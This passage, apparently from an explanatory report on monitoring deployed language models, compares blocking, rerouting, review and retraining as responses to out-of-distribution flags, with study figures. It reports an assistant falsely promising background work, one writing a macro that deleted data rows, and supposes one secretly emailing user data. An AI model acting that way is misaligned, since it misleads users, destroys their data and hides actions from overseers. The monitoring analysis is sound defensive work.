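**Blocking** is the only response that prevents harm without any further check. Ganguly and colleagues built their detector into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so that it could check an answer every 20 tokens and stop it partway through. In their tests with a very small model, this slowed generation by at most 6%. But every false flag blocks a good answer. If one flag in 200 is correct, as in the earlier example of a million conversations, blocking is worthwhile only if a bad answer does about 200 times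 as much damage as blocking a good one. That may be true of an assistant that can transfer money or delete files, but it is unlikely for one that summarizes news.

**Rerouting** sends the flagged conversation to a slower but more careful check, or to a different model. Ganguly and colleagues suggest this for borderline cases, with a detector that needs little computation to screen all the traffic and a reasoning model to assess the user's intent. The second stage can use far more computation per conversation because only a small share of conversations reaches it. The user may notice only a short delay. The second stage needs its own test, since a more elaborate check is not always better. In MOOD, a model that checked conversations against written rules caught only 18.2% of unsafe ones on average, less than half as many as the simple guard model.

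**Review** after the fact does not inconvenience users and can reveal failures that nobody had thought to look for, but it comes too late to prevent the first cases. OpenAI has described a system of this kind, though without an OOD score. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), language models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, examine whether the assistant was at fault, and group the problems they find by theme. The conversations come only from users whose settings allow this use of their data.

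Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. This is a weak signal by itself, so the models that read the conversations do most of the detection. In one case, the assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet macro that deleted rows of data.

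Both examples involve ordinary requests, which an OOD detector on the input would probably have let through. But a user's mood can reveal a problem only if the user reacts to it, and a user might never react if an assistant secretly emailed their data to a stranger. Selecting conversations by OOD score could give the same reviewers a different sample, including conversations that ended happily.

**Adding flagged conversations to the training data** is the only response that improves the monitor itself. The conversations have to be reviewed first, because harmless ones go into the detector's reference set, as with the Swahili examples, while harmful ones go into the guard model's training data. Training on the harmful ones can also help with related failures. When Feng and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 9B classifier on hidden tool use, its recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%.

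If an operator added all flagged conversations to the reference set automatically, the detector would gradually stop flagging the failures it was supposed to catch. Even if the operator carefully reviews conversations before adding them, a larger reference set changes the scores of all other texts, so the operator has to reset the threshold on held-out normal conversations.
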